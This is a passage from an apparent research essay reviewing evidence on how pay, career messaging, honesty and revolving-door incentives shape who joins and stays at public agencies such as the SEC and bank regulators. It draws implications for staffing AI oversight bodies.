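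The career posters attracted applicants with somewhat better school exam results, and 25% of them hoped for a higher-ranking health job, compared with 19% elsewhere. On average they seemed less attached to their communities, though that difference could be due to chance, and it disappeared among the best-qualified applicants. Ashraf and colleagues explain this by arguing that able people give up more by applying, so those who do apply must care more about the work. The previous section used the same reasoning to explain devotion among skilled regulators. The data are consistent with this explanation but too imprecise to rule out a difference among the best-qualified applicants.

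Local panels then chose mostly from the best-qualified applicants. As a result, the recruits from the career districts were more able than the others and about as devoted. They made 29% more household visits and held twice as many community meetings. In the areas they served, 30% more women gave birth at a health centre, and the share of young children who were underweight was 25% lower. They didn't leave any sooner than the others. By 2019, only five of the 307 health workers who had started in 2012 had applied for the training that leads to a senior post.

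A similar experiment in Uganda found the opposite. BRAC, a large development charity, was recruiting women as part-time health promoters who would visit households, check on pregnant women and new mothers, and sell goods such as soap and cooking oil. They got no salary but kept a margin on what they sold. Deserranno (2019), in *Financial Incentives as Signals*, varied what 4,863 potential applicants heard about the earnings. Leaflets gave either the highest monthly income among existing promoters (200,000 shillings, or about $59), the average (30,000, or $9) or the lowest (7,000, or $2), according to a summary by J-PAL, a network of researchers who run such trials, titled *Advertising Higher Earnings during Recruitment Processes for Community Service Providers in Uganda*. All three figures were true, and what a promoter could earn was the same everywhere.

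The highest figure brought in three applicants per vacancy instead of two, and it changed which women applied. In an earlier version of the study, Deserranno (2015), in *Essays in Development Economics*, reports that women who had volunteered in health care were 36% less likely to apply when they saw the highest figure than when they saw the lowest, while women who had never volunteered were three times as likely to apply. Among the 301 women whom BRAC appointed, those recruited with the highest figure gave 55% less when they had a chance to donate privately to a public health charity.

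They also did less of the work that BRAC cared about, including checking on pregnant women and new mothers. Over two years they were 14 percentage points more likely to quit. Some may have quit out of disappointment, since the leaflet had mentioned 200,000 shillings and few promoters earn close to that. When Deserranno allowed for differences in the recruits' motivation, the gap in quitting shrank by 40% and was no longer statistically significant. She concludes that the gap was largely due to who had joined, though disappointment could still account for much of the other 60%.

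### Why the same idea worked in two countries and failed in a third

Deserranno argues that the women did not know the job and used the pay to guess what it involved. She asked a separate group of about 6,800 women for their views of the post after they read the leaflet. Of those who saw the lowest figure, 40% thought that promoters did the job mainly for their own gain, compared with 47% of those who saw the highest. Women who wanted to help their neighbours concluded that the job was mostly selling soap. The Mexican and Zambian posts were also new, but neither involved selling anything, so a good salary or a career ladder gave applicants less reason to doubt that the work was public service.

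Higher pay also had less scope to raise skill in Uganda than in Zambia. Education varied little among the Ugandan candidates, and Deserranno suggests that this is why higher earnings did not attract better-educated women. The loss of motivation decided the result because no gain in ability offset it. BRAC also had only two or three applicants to choose from in each village, while the Zambian panels interviewed nearly five for each post and could reject the less suitable ones.

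The pay offers also varied far more in Uganda, where the highest figure was almost 30 times the lowest, than in Mexico, where the higher salary was a third above the lower one. Deserranno measured motivation by watching women give away real money, while Dal Bó and colleagues relied on what applicants wrote about themselves. A test with real money might have found some loss of motivation in Mexico too, and the lower rate of charity work there is a hint of it.

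Changing the recruitment message doesn't always have much effect. Voors, Humphreys and colleagues studied agricultural advisers in Sierra Leone in *Effects of economic and social incentives on bureaucratic quality*. They found that community monitoring and financial incentives improved services, but reported "no good news" on recruitment.

### Honesty among would-be officials

An AI evaluator may see a lab's confidential results, and few people can check her work, so it matters whether public jobs attract honest people. Asking applicants whether they are honest is not much use, so economists give people a chance to cheat that nobody can detect in any single case, then use the totals to estimate how much the group cheated.

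Hanna and Wang (2014), in *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service*, had 669 final-year students in Bangalore roll a die 42 times in private and write down the results. Each roll paid half a rupee per point. Honest students would average about 147 points. The average student reported 168, and 34% reported totals that an honest person would reach only about once in a hundred attempts, which is too many for luck alone to explain.

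The students with suspiciously high totals were 6.3% more likely to want a government job. Students who kept more money for themselves instead of giving it to charity also tended to prefer government work. To test whether the dice task predicts conduct in office, Hanna and Wang gave it to 165 government nurses. Inspectors had been checking the nurses' attendance with surprise visits. Nurses with above-average totals were 7.1% more likely to be absent on days for which they were paid. The nurses cheated much less than the students, perhaps because they played at work and for sweets instead of cash.

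Barfort, Harmon and colleagues (2015), in *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service*, ran a similar test with 862 students of law, economics and political science at the University of Copenhagen. These fields supply most of Denmark's senior civil servants, and their graduates divide fairly evenly between the public and private sectors. In each of 40 rounds, students silently guessed a number from one to six, saw a die roll on the screen, and only then reported their guess. They earned two kroner, about 33 US cents, each time the reported guess matched the roll.

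An honest student guesses right one time in six. If she lies in a share $\theta$ of the rounds, she reports a win in all of those and in one sixth of the rest. Turning this around gives an estimate of how often she lied, where $Y$ is the number of wins she reported:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{6}{5}\left(\frac{Y}{40} - \frac{1}{6}\right)$$

A student who reported 20 wins would therefore have an estimated cheat rate of 40%, close to the average of 42%. The estimate is rough for any one person, but the errors largely cancel out when researchers compare groups. Roughly one student in six hardly ever cheated, and about one in five cheated almost every time.

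More honest students in Copenhagen were more likely to prefer public service. Those who put public administration among their top two career choices cheated 36% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. The students were still at university, so a public workplace could not have made them honest. When 155 of them had graduated and found work, their earlier preferences predicted quite well which sector they had joined. Olsen, Hjorth and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioral Dishonesty in the Public Sector*, likewise found a strong link between honesty and public service motivation among 441 prospective public employees in Denmark.

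Pay is one possible explanation for the opposite results. Danish public employers pay new graduates in these fields about 5,000 kroner (about $830) a month less than private ones. In many poorer countries with serious corruption, public employees earn more than they would elsewhere and may also be able to take bribes. Graduates who mainly want money would therefore choose the private sector in Copenhagen and the government in Bangalore.

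Barfort and colleagues tested the role of pay by asking the Danish students which sector they would choose at nine different pay gaps. Students who would choose the public sector even if private jobs paid 20,000 kroner a month more had cheated 31% of the time, compared with 43% for the others. The difference narrowed as public pay rose and reversed once public jobs paid at least 10,000 kroner more. High enough public pay could apparently produce something like the Indian pattern in Denmark. However, the choices were hypothetical, and the survey did not vary the opportunities for corruption, which may matter as much as pay.

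The pattern had little to do with ability. Danish students with better school grades were neither more honest nor less keen on public service, and Hanna and Wang found no link between ability and cheating. The Danish result fits poorly with Bond and Glode's model, which suggests that the ablest students would avoid the lower-paid sector. But school grades only loosely predict what a law firm or a bank would pay, and the students were choosing a first job, before differences in earning power had fully emerged.

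### Are public employees more cautious?

Researchers usually measure personal risk aversion with a choice of gambles. Barfort and colleagues offered their students five coin-toss lotteries. The safest paid 80 kroner on either result, and the riskiest paid 200 kroner for heads and nothing for tails. Students who picked one of the two riskiest lotteries were 5.9 percentage points less likely to prefer public service. This difference is small, and if there were no real difference, chance would produce one this large about 9% of the time. Students who cared most about job security were no more interested in public work than other students. Hanna and Wang found no difference in risk aversion between Indian students who wanted government jobs and those who wanted private ones.

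Studies of people already in work, and of larger samples, have found more caution among public employees. In a 2012 study by Buurman, Dur and two colleagues, Dutch workers could choose a gift certificate, a lottery ticket or a donation to charity as a reward for completing a survey. Public employees chose the lottery ticket less often than private ones. Early in their careers they were also more likely to choose the donation, but this difference disappeared with longer service and eventually reversed. Pfeifer found in 2011 that Germans who disliked risk tended to go into public employment, and that attitudes to career risk mattered more than attitudes to risk in general.

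These studies suggest that some of the difference in caution exists before people start work, but that it is small or absent among graduates with good prospects. The Dutch finding on donations doesn't prove that public service makes people less generous, because the most generous may have left, or long-serving staff may feel that they already give enough through their work.

Choices between gambles are also an imperfect measure of caution, because a survey could easily record people as risk-averse when they had misread the question. Dal Bó and colleagues asked their Mexican applicants to choose between 2.5 million pesos for certain and a lottery that would pay either 2.5 million or 5 million. The lottery could not pay less than the certain option, yet 39% turned it down. Applicants in the high-wage towns, who had scored better on the reasoning test, made this mistake less often.

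For AI oversight, the weak results for students are probably more relevant. An evaluator who could work at an AI lab is more like a Copenhagen economics graduate than the average public employee, a category that includes teachers, clerks and bus drivers. The evidence therefore gives little reason to expect that an AI oversight body would be staffed mostly by risk-averse people.

### What carries over to AI specialists

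The clearest obstacle to applying these results to AI safety regulators is the applicants' other job options. The Mexican applicants had earned an average of 4,276 pesos a month in their last job, slightly more than the lower salary on offer and slightly less than the higher one. Only 14% of them had a job when they applied. In rural Zambia, just over half of the people qualified to apply had done no paid work in the previous year.

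Dal Bó and colleagues estimate that raising pay by a third would get the Mexican government about 70% more recruits. That estimate is not a reliable guide to hiring at an AI oversight body. Suppose the body pays 100 and a lab pays 300. Engineers will take the public job only if they value doing public work at 200 or more. Raising the public salary by a third, to 133, lowers that threshold to 167, so the raise adds only the engineers who value public work at between 167 and 200. Nobody knows how many there are, but if most engineers value it at 50, the raise will attract very few.

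The Zambian argument about devotion, by contrast, should apply more strongly to AI, because few professions reward ability as highly as AI research does. The Danish results suggest that a gifted engineer who gives up most of her pay to test models for the government is also likely to be honest. But the experiments can't show why she wants the job. She might want to serve the public, slow down AI, or get early access to the most powerful models, and these motives would lead to different kinds of oversight.

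A better salary at an oversight body probably wouldn't put off devoted applicants as the high figure did in Uganda. These bodies are new, so applicants do have to guess what the work is like, but they are unlikely to think the job is about money if it still pays well below what labs pay. Emphasising career prospects seems riskier. The Zambian posters advertised promotion within the health service, so people who wanted to be promoted had good reason to serve it well. If an AI institute advertises itself as a good career step, some applicants will assume the next step is a job at a lab.

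The Zambian success also depended on selection panels being able to recognise the best candidates, which school exam results made easy. An oversight body that attracts excellent AI researchers would lose much of the benefit if nobody there could tell them from merely confident ones, and a new body is the most likely to have this problem. Slow hiring would do further damage. Mexico lost many candidates within a month, and AI specialists have more offers to choose from.

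The recruits in Mexico, Zambia and Uganda were all there to help people who wanted help. A health worker who cares about her neighbours will visit more of them, and they will welcome it. But a regulator sometimes has to refuse a company what it wants, and in Buurman and Dur's model the most sympathetic officials are the least willing to do that. None of the three field experiments measured strictness, so they are better evidence about competence and effort than about stance. The closest thing to such an experiment on staff who police an industry that could pay them far more is a pay rise at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which competes with Wall Street for lawyers and economists.

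## Who joins and who leaves financial regulators

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) raised its lawyers' pay by more than 30% in 2001 and 2002. The records of who then stayed are useful mainly for studying attitudes, because they show the political views of the lawyers a regulator retains by paying more. The largest set of career records for studying skills comes from the agencies that regulate American banks.

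### How long skilled bank regulators stay

National labour surveys include too few bank regulators to be much use for studying them. The main American survey covers about 60,000 households but only about two government financial examiners a year. In *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) used online CVs instead. They searched a professional networking website for everyone who had ever listed a job at the Federal Reserve, another federal banking agency or a state banking department, and found 34,064 people after removing duplicates. For each year from 1988 to 2013, they worked out whether each person worked for a regulator, worked in the private sector, was studying or was unemployed.

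These people moved between regulation and the private sector less often than talk of a revolving door might suggest. About 9% did so in an average year, counting moves in both directions. About 20% of a comparison group, who had worked for the same companies but never for a regulator, changed jobs each year.

Lucca and colleagues counted anyone with a master's degree, doctorate or law degree as highly educated. This group made up just over two-fifths of the sample and stayed in regulation about two years less than the others, a big difference when the median stay was six years. They were about 5 percentage points less likely to stay more than three years, and about 11 points less likely to stay more than five.

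Regulators also left more often when the economy was doing well. In the 1990s, about 3.5% of the sample left for the private sector each year outside recessions. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the rate was typically about 1.4 percentage points lower around a recession. More people also left in states where banks were making good profits. The economy affected departures about equally among people with and without advanced degrees, which doesn't fit the prediction of Bond and Glode's model that a boom draws away the skilled regulators and leaves the rest. An AI oversight body should therefore expect to lose more staff while the AI industry is booming, though not necessarily its best staff.

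Degrees are a crude measure of skill. A doctorate in statistics counts the same as any MBA, and a CV doesn't show who was good at finding problems in a bank's accounts. The measure also uses the highest degree a person ever earned, so a junior analyst who spent two years at the Federal Reserve and then left to take an MBA counts as a highly educated regulator with a short stay. Such cases could account for some of the two-year difference. Because Lucca and colleagues searched by employer, their sample also mixes bank examiners with research economists and interns, who leave for different reasons.

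A yes-or-no measure of education would be even less useful at an AI oversight body. If most of the evaluators there had advanced degrees, it would put most of them in the same category, whether or not they could find a hidden capability in a model.

Stays in bank regulation became shorter over time. On the trend line that Lucca and colleagues fitted, 88% of people who started in 1988 stayed for at least three years, compared with 64% of those who started two decades later. Some of this decline may be an artefact of using CVs as the data source. Someone who spent a single year at an agency in 1988 may well have dropped that job from their CV by 2013, so short stays are probably easier to find among recent recruits.

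### The pay gap in finance

A growing pay gap is a possible reason for the shorter stays. *Wages and Human Capital in the U.S. Finance Industry* (Philippon and Reshef, 2012) compares finance with the rest of the American private sector from 1909 to 2006. Until 1990, people in finance earned about as much as people elsewhere with similar education, but by 2006 they earned 50% more. In 1980, top executives in finance earned ten times as much as the best-paid regulators who were not political appointees. By 2005 they earned over 60 times as much, or 40 times without bonuses.

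Philippon and Reshef conclude that the gap in pay made it "impossible for regulators to attract and retain highly skilled financial workers". This is an inference, because their data cover regulators' pay but not their skill, and the gap in skill may have been narrower than the gap in pay. They acknowledge that education is a far from perfect measure of ability. In an earlier version of the study, *Wages and Human Capital in the U.S. Financial Industry* (2009), they estimated that 30% to 50% of the difference in pay between finance and other industries was rent, which is pay above what it takes to attract someone with the same abilities. Any part of the gap between bankers' and regulators' pay that is rent doesn't reflect a difference in skill, but it still gives regulators a reason to leave.

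Pay in finance had also become less predictable, which makes it worth less to a cautious person. Philippon and Reshef calculate that someone moderately averse to risk, with no savings, would value the 50% premium at only 20% to 30%. Risk aversion could therefore keep some people at a regulator even when the pay gap is large.

The pay gap also shrinks in a slump. VoxEU's *Are bankers paid too much*, a column about the same research, predicted that regulators would be able to hire skilled people cheaply in 2009, as they had in the 1930s. Lucca and colleagues did find that more people moved into regulation after the financial crisis, but they think much of the increase came from jobs that new banking rules created at the agencies.

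The SEC shows that a regulator can pay far less than industry and still recruit people who would have had good offers elsewhere. *The Liberal Tilt of Financial Regulators* (Chen, Kalmenovitz and Sosyura, 2026) reports that 37% of the SEC's lawyers went to one of the 14 most prestigious American law schools, compared with 14% of lawyers who had spent their whole careers in the private sector. The SEC's lawyers were also twice as likely to have a first degree from an Ivy League university. A typical SEC lawyer could have earned about $164,000 a year more at a large law firm. The comparison with the private sector makes the SEC look better than a comparison with its usual opponents would, because they work for elite firms, while the private sector also includes lawyers who draft wills in small towns.

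### Why the SEC's lawyers are mostly Democrats

By law, no more than three of the SEC's five commissioners may belong to the same party. No such rule applies to the staff. Chen and colleagues obtained the SEC's payroll records for 1996 to 2023 through freedom of information requests and matched about 4,500 lawyers to voter registrations and political donations. Democrats outnumbered Republicans four to one. They were in the majority at all 12 of the SEC's offices, including those in Texas and Utah, and they made up at least 70% of new recruits under every president from Clinton to Biden. (These shares leave out independents.)

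The four-to-one ratio of Democrats to Republicans at the SEC doesn't show how much sorting took place, because American lawyers lean Democratic anyway. Among lawyers registered with one of the two parties, Democrats made up 63% in the private sector, 71% at other securities regulators and about 80% at the SEC. Graduates of particular law schools, or people who grew up near Washington, might also be more Democratic and more likely to work for the government.

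To deal with this, Chen and colleagues compared Democrats and Republicans who had graduated from the same law school in the same year, and allowed for differences in sex, race and home state. They made the comparison in three ways:

| What the lawyers did after law school | Average chance in the sample | Difference for Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Took a government or nonprofit job at some point | About 64% | 7.2 points higher (11% more likely) |
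| Joined the SEC, among lawyers who either did so or stayed in the private sector throughout | About 2.3% | 0.8 points higher (34% more likely) |
| Joined the SEC, among lawyers who took any government or nonprofit job | About 1.3% | 0.05 points higher (could easily be chance) |

Few lawyers join the SEC, so the 34% difference amounts to only eight lawyers in every thousand. The bottom row matters more for stance, because it shows that among lawyers who had already chosen public or nonprofit work, party did not predict who went to the SEC. Democrats seem to have been drawn to public service in general rather than to policing Wall Street in particular.

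The party gap looks like a selection effect, since the job itself probably didn't turn lawyers into Democrats. Chen and colleagues found only 93 changes of party in the records, less than 0.3% of the yearly observations, and moves from Republican to Democrat were about as common as the reverse. Self-selection may not explain the whole gap, however, because the records list who joined but not who applied. Democrats were about 15% to 17% more likely than Republicans to reach senior ranks, and senior lawyers who are mostly Democrats may prefer to hire people like themselves.

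Democrats also stayed longer. Among lawyers of the same rank in the same office and year, they were 21% to 27% less likely to leave, a difference of 1.4 to 1.9 percentage points a year, depending on what else Chen and colleagues controlled for. These figures imply that roughly 6.3% of Democrats and 7.9% of Republicans leave each year. At those rates, 52% of Democrats and 44% of Republicans would remain after ten years, so a group hired with four Democrats for each Republican would then have nearly five for each.

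Chen and colleagues attribute both patterns to public service motivation and a weaker interest in money. As evidence, they found that Democrats who left the SEC were 29% to 34% more likely than Republicans to go straight to a nonprofit. Risk aversion might also explain part of the pattern. They cite research in which Republicans were more willing to take risks, and SEC salaries depend less on performance than private-sector salaries do.

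### The pay rise of 2001 and 2002

To test whether Republicans left more often because they were better lawyers and got better offers, Chen and colleagues collected the academic records of 500 randomly chosen SEC lawyers. Democrats and Republicans from the same law schools were about equally likely to have graduated with honours or worked on a law journal, and none of the small differences was statistically significant. With only 500 lawyers, though, the test could have missed a gap of ten percentage points. It also didn't measure qualities that don't earn students honours, such as professional connections.

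The pay rise provides a better test of why Republicans were leaving. To stop losing staff to the private sector, the SEC used special authority from Congress to raise lawyers' salaries by about 15% in one year and 18% in the next, or 36% in all. This was a natural experiment, meaning a change that researchers didn't arrange but can analyse as if they had. The SEC raised everyone's pay under the same scales, regardless of party, without changing anyone's ability or connections. The rise should therefore have persuaded more Republicans to stay if they had been leaving for the money, but not if they had been leaving only because they were more able.

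Chen and colleagues followed only lawyers who already worked at the SEC before 2001, so that people attracted by the higher salary couldn't affect the result. From 1998 to 2000, Republicans were about six percentage points more likely than Democrats to leave in any given year. From 2001 to 2003, the difference was less than two points.

This suggests that pay can change the mix of attitudes at a regulator as well as the number of people who stay. A regulator that raises salaries to keep its most able staff may also keep more people with a particular outlook. The reverse should happen when a regulator's pay falls behind. Chen and colleagues estimate that the pay gap between the SEC and large law firms grew from just over $180,000 in 2009 to about $300,000 in 2023, after inflation. Meanwhile, the Democratic share rose from around 77% before the financial crisis to 83% in 2023. The pay gap may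 not be the only reason, since the SEC's offices in strongly Democratic cities such as New York and San Francisco also grew faster than the rest.

The pay rise is weaker evidence than the experiments in Mexico and Zambia because other things changed at the same time. George W. Bush became president in January 2001, which may have made some Republican lawyers happier to stay at the SEC. The economy also went into recession that year. Chen and colleagues' method removes the effect of anything that influenced both parties equally, but not of events that affected Republicans more. Because it compares the two parties, it also can't show how many departures the pay rise prevented overall, only that the change was greater among Republicans.

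Another of their tests covers the whole period from 2000 to 2023 and doesn't depend on the events of 2001. Republicans were more likely to leave when the pay gap for their rank widened, while Democrats showed little or no response in two of the three versions of the analysis. Republicans also tended to join earlier in their careers and when the gap was $9,000 to $11,400 smaller. Chen and colleagues think Republicans were more likely to treat the SEC as training for a private job, much like the young regulators in Bond and Glode's model.

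### Whether a lawyer's party affects the outcome of a case

The political mix of the SEC's staff can matter because its lawyers have a lot of discretion. They decide how far to take an investigation, which violations to allege and what penalty to recommend. About 89% of defendants settle, and the same lawyers negotiate the terms, although the commissioners must approve them.

Chen and colleagues examined 486 SEC cases from 2002 to 2023. They compared cases in which the supervising lawyer and the defendant belonged to opposing political parties with all the others. When the defendant was a company, they used the chief executive's party. In the opposing-party cases, the SEC was about three percentage points less likely to drop the case and about seven points more likely to impose a financial penalty. The penalties were 42% larger, a difference of about $10.7 million for the average case. The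 SEC was also 9 to 14 points more likely to ban the defendant from the industry or from running a public company.

Supervisors might have treated everyone alike but had worse cases when the defendant belonged to the other party. Chen and colleagues looked for signs of this and found none:

- A supervisor's party didn't predict which defendants the supervisor was assigned. When the researchers simulated 1,000 rounds of assignment based only on things like experience and workload, opposing parties met about as often as they had in reality.
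- The two groups of cases were similar on paper. They were about equally likely to involve fraud, intentional wrongdoing or the Justice Department.
- Investors didn't think one group was worse. A company's shares fell by about 10% on average after the first news of misconduct, long before the SEC had chosen a supervisor, and the fall was about the same in both groups. The groups differed only once the cases ended, when companies whose supervisor came from the opposing party lost 2.7 percentage points more.

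Because some supervisors may have been harsher than others, Chen and colleagues also compared cases handled by the same supervisor. The estimates hardly changed in size, but they became less certain because few supervisors had handled both kinds of case. The difference in bans remained clear, the difference in penalty size became only weakly significant, and the difference in the chance of any penalty could have been luck.

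These checks make a hidden difference between the cases less likely, but Chen and colleagues accept that they can't rule one out. The defendant's own party is a particular problem because about 76% of supervisors were Democrats and only 10% were Republicans, so when the parties differed, the defendant was usually a Republican facing a Democrat. If Republican defendants tended to bargain harder or admit less, they might have received heavier penalties from any supervisor, and the figures would look much the same. Chen and colleagues control for whether the defendant and the head of the SEC came from opposing parties, but they don't list the defendant's own party among their controls. Only the cases handled by the few Republican supervisors can help separate the effect of a party mismatch from the effect of the defendant being a Republican.

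The effect, if real, could have causes other than lawyers punishing their political opponents. Lawyers may go easy on people who share their views, or interpret the same email differently depending on how much they trust its author. They may also investigate more thoroughly when they dislike a defendant, as officials can in Prendergast's model, in which case the heavier penalties might be the right ones. Chen and colleagues don't try to determine the correct penalties.

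### From party to strictness, and from the SEC to AI

The share of Democrats at the SEC may be a poor measure of how strict the agency is. Chen and colleagues cite a 2024 survey in which 82% of Democrats said that government regulation was necessary to protect the public interest, while 65% of Republicans said that it did more harm than good. But their results on penalties concern a partisan mismatch between supervisor and defendant, in either direction, and don't show that Democratic lawyers are stricter with everyone. A Republican who gives up a law firm's salary to police the stock market is also unlikely to be a typical Republican. Self-selection could therefore leave the SEC's Republicans and Democrats much closer in their views on regulation than voters in the two parties are.

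Regulation can also be lenient for reasons other than regulators' attitudes. *Regulatory Capture in Banking and Consequences for Financial Market Regulation* attributes the leniency of American state bank regulators partly to an attitude, their concern for the local economy, and partly to differences in staff and money. Outsiders can mistake a shortage of capable examiners for a lenient attitude.

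Financial regulators also differ in their politics. Engelberg, Henriksson and colleagues compared the language of SEC commissioners and Federal Reserve governors with phrases typical of each party in Congress in *The Partisanship of Financial Regulators*. Partisanship among the commissioners reached a record high between 2010 and 2019, while the Federal Reserve remained relatively nonpartisan. Commissioners and governors are political appointees, not career staff, but if two American financial regulators can differ this much, the SEC is a poor guide to a body that tests AI models.

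An American AI oversight body might attract Democrats, as the SEC does, because they are more drawn to public service. But if most engineers at AI labs were Democrats too, the two workforces would differ little by party. American party labels mean even less in London and Brussels. A person's party may also be a poor guide to how dangerous they think AI is, which is the attitude that matters most for AI oversight.

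Pay could affect who stays at an AI regulator, as it did at the SEC. The SEC staff who cared least about the pay gap tended to share a political outlook, so a wider gap would make that outlook more common among the staff. If the people most worried about AI are the least tempted by a lab's salary, each rise in lab pay would leave an AI oversight body with a more worried staff. Chen and colleagues could find lawyers' party affiliations in voter files, but no public register records what people believe about AI, so a researcher would have to ask the staff directly.

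## How past and future industry jobs affect regulators' decisions

Maya, the hypothetical engineer who chose the oversight body over a lab, is testing a new model from a company that might hire her next year. The leniency hypothesis predicts that officials favour firms that may later employ them, so she would go easy on the model. The skill-display hypothesis predicts that officials are strict because strictness demonstrates or builds their skills, so she would test the model more rigorously than required. Both would be incentive effects. In *Leave the Door Open?*, Eckstein, Granov and Shillo also describe a more cynical kind of strictness, in which officials extend the rules so that companies will need to hire people who understand them.

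Officials' past jobs can also affect their decisions. Someone who spent ten years at a bank knows where banks hide their losses, but may also feel that outsiders misunderstand bankers. Legal scholars call it "cultural capture" when officials adopt an industry's attitudes without expecting any reward.

### Patent examiners and SEC lawyers

Some of the best-known evidence for leniency comes from the US patent office, where examiners decide whether an invention deserves a patent. Tabakovic and Wollmann found in 2018 that examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. Those patents received fewer citations, which suggests that the examiners had approved weaker applications.

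A 2015 study by deHaan and colleagues found that SEC lawyers who went on to private jobs had enforced the law more aggressively than their colleagues. Similarly, Lucca and colleagues traced bank regulators through their online CVs and found that more of them left for the private sector when enforcement was intense. In *Between Boardrooms and the Beltway* (2024), Duchin and Wang review many such studies and call the findings inconclusive. One of these studies, by Tenekedjieva (2020), found that insurance commissioners who later joined the private sector had been more lenient.

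All these researchers looked at which job an official eventually took, then examined her earlier decisions. Selection can produce the same patterns without any incentive effect. An examiner may approve a firm's patents because she knows its technology and thinks well of it, and the firm may hire her for the same reasons. An aggressive SEC lawyer may be a good lawyer who would have fought as hard if she had planned to stay at the agency until retirement.

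### A salary that officials avoid reaching

*Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) avoided this problem by studying officials who were still in government. It used a cooling-off rule that bars senior federal employees, for one year after they leave, from contacting their old agency on someone else's behalf or advising foreign entities. For example, a former SEC lawyer at a law firm couldn't write to SEC staff or meet with them, but she could advise colleagues who did.

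The rule defines seniority by basic pay. In 2021 it covered anyone earning $172,400 or more, so a small pay rise could make an official's next job less valuable. Officials who didn't care about outside jobs would take the rise, but those who did might turn down a promotion or accept smaller rises to stay below the threshold. Salaries would then cluster just below the threshold, with few just above it.

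To measure the pile and the gap, Kalmenovitz and colleagues obtained federal payroll records for 2004 to 2021 and counted the employees in each $1,000 salary band at each agency. They fitted a smooth curve to the bands away from the threshold to estimate how many employees would have been near it without the rule. The curve allowed for the clusters that form anyway at the top of each pay grade.

Suppose the curve predicts 100 officials earning up to $6,000 above the threshold, but the records contain only 50, and there are 50 more than expected just below it. Half of the officials who would have earned slightly too much have apparently held their pay down. Since the gap is $6,000 wide, those keenest to stay below the threshold gave up about $6,000 a year.

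The sacrifice depends on how much an official wants the outside job. In the model that Kalmenovitz and colleagues use, the largest share of her pay that she will give up is

$$\frac{\Delta w}{w} = \frac{\lambda\,\theta\,\tau}{r-\mu}$$

where $\lambda$ is the yearly chance of a private offer, $\theta$ is the value of the private job relative to her present one, and $\tau$ is the share of that value that the cooling-off rule destroys. The discount rate is $r$, and $\mu$ is the growth rate of pay. With invented values of 10% for $\lambda$, 1.2 for $\theta$, 3% for $\tau$, 10% for $r$ and 4% for $\mu$, she would give up 6% of her salary, or about $10,300. Because $\theta$ also takes account of things like lost prestige, it can be low even when the private job pays well. For someone who would never leave, $\theta$ is zero and the threshold doesn't matter.

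Clustering appeared at 33 of the 166 agencies, including the SEC and two banking regulators, but not at the Environmental Protection Agency or the Social Security Administration. At the 33 agencies, about half of the officials responded to the rule, and the most responsive gave up $6,388 a year, or 7.4% of the average salary.

The estimate of "half of the officials" comes from people whose pay would otherwise have been just above the threshold, so it may not hold for their junior colleagues. Only about 4% of the employees whom Kalmenovitz and colleagues could track at these agencies were ever paid within $5,000 below the threshold.

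The estimated size of the effect also changed a great deal as the research developed. *Closing the Revolving Door* (2023), the Drexel LeBow business school's summary of a talk Kalmenovitz gave in April 2023, has quite different figures from the July and October drafts.

| | April 2023 (Drexel LeBow) | July 2023 (Kalmenovitz and colleagues) | October 2023 (Kalmenovitz and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
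| Agencies with clustering | 13 | 35 | 33 |
| Officials who respond | 32% | 31% | 50% |
| Pay that the keenest give up | $4,000 (5%) | $11,275 (15%) | $6,388 (7%) |
| How many fewer regulations these agencies have | 51% | 51% | 15% |

The list of agencies with significant clustering also changed between July and October. The tax authority, for example, was only on the October list. It is therefore much more certain that clustering exists than how large it is.

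Several tests suggest that the cooling-off rule causes the clustering. SEC staff were exempt from the rule until 2014 and clustered only after the exemption ended. When Kalmenovitz and colleagues repeated the analysis with a false threshold $20,000 lower, they found clustering at only two agencies.

The officials who clustered received nearly 30% more promotions over their careers than others with similar pay, and their bonuses were 22% higher, so poor performance does not explain the clustering. They were also more likely to leave government. If the same is true of AI oversight bodies, the staff who most want to keep open the option of working at a lab may be among the best.

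### Whether officials who want to leave are more lenient

Clustering shows that officials value outside jobs. To find out whether they also do anyone favours, Kalmenovitz and colleagues compared agencies where officials clustered with those where they didn't. In the October draft, the agencies with clustering had 15% fewer paperwork regulations, and companies and the public spent 2.1 million fewer hours a month complying with them. In the July draft, which allowed for about 50 differences between agencies, the gap in the number of regulations was 51%.

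This part of the evidence is correlational. Kalmenovitz and colleagues point out that nobody assigned clustering to agencies at random, and whatever leads officials to cluster may also reduce the number of rules. Agencies with clustering are more independent and regulate better-paid industries. The number of forms is also a strange measure of leniency, because an agency that pays pensions to millions of people needs many forms however it treats companies.

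The end of the SEC's exemption is a better test. Kalmenovitz and colleagues followed 609 enforcement lawyers whose pay was within $5,000 of the threshold at some point between 2010 and 2017. Before 2014, lawyers just above and just below the threshold brought similar numbers of cases. Once the rule applied, those above it brought more cases than those below, including more fraud cases and more contested cases. As the leniency hypothesis predicts, the lawyers whose outside prospects had worsened became relatively stricter.

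However, the lawyers could choose which side of the threshold to be on. The share below it rose from 64% before the change to 94% afterwards. The few who remained above it presumably cared least about leaving, and they may already have been the SEC's most committed enforcers. Kalmenovitz and colleagues compared lawyers in the same office and year and allowed for length of service, but that doesn't remove differences in commitment. Part of the apparent incentive effect could therefore be a selection effect.

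### What firms gain from hiring former regulators

The prospect of an industry job gives officials a reason to be lenient if firms hire former regulators in return for favours, but a reason to be good at their work if firms hire them for their expertise.

In *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, Shive and Forster (2017) studied American financial firms that hired former regulators as executives. In the quarter after such a hire, measures of the firm's risk fell and its risk management became more active. The change was larger when the executive came from an agency that directly monitors financial risk. The firms also paid these executives a premium. These findings fit the idea that firms hired former regulators for their knowledge, although a firm that had already decided to become safer might hire one to help.

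*The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* reports that share prices rose by an average of 0.6% relative to the industry on the day these hires were announced. Investors may have expected better management or gentler treatment from regulators, and we can't tell which from the price alone. Shive and Forster also didn't measure how these people had behaved as regulators, so their results support the skill-display hypothesis only indirectly.

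### Agency heads with industry careers

Duchin and Wang traced the careers of the heads of 50 federal agencies between 2000 and 2022, and found that 69% had worked in the private sector before the appointment and 64% went there afterwards. The average head moved between the two sectors 2.5 times over a career.

Duchin and Wang found that agencies took 53% more enforcement actions a year under heads with industry careers than under other heads, after controlling for the year and for lasting differences between agencies. Penalties totaled nearly six times as much, though a few enormous settlements might explain much of the difference. These heads also issued more rules that added regulation, but not more rules that removed it.

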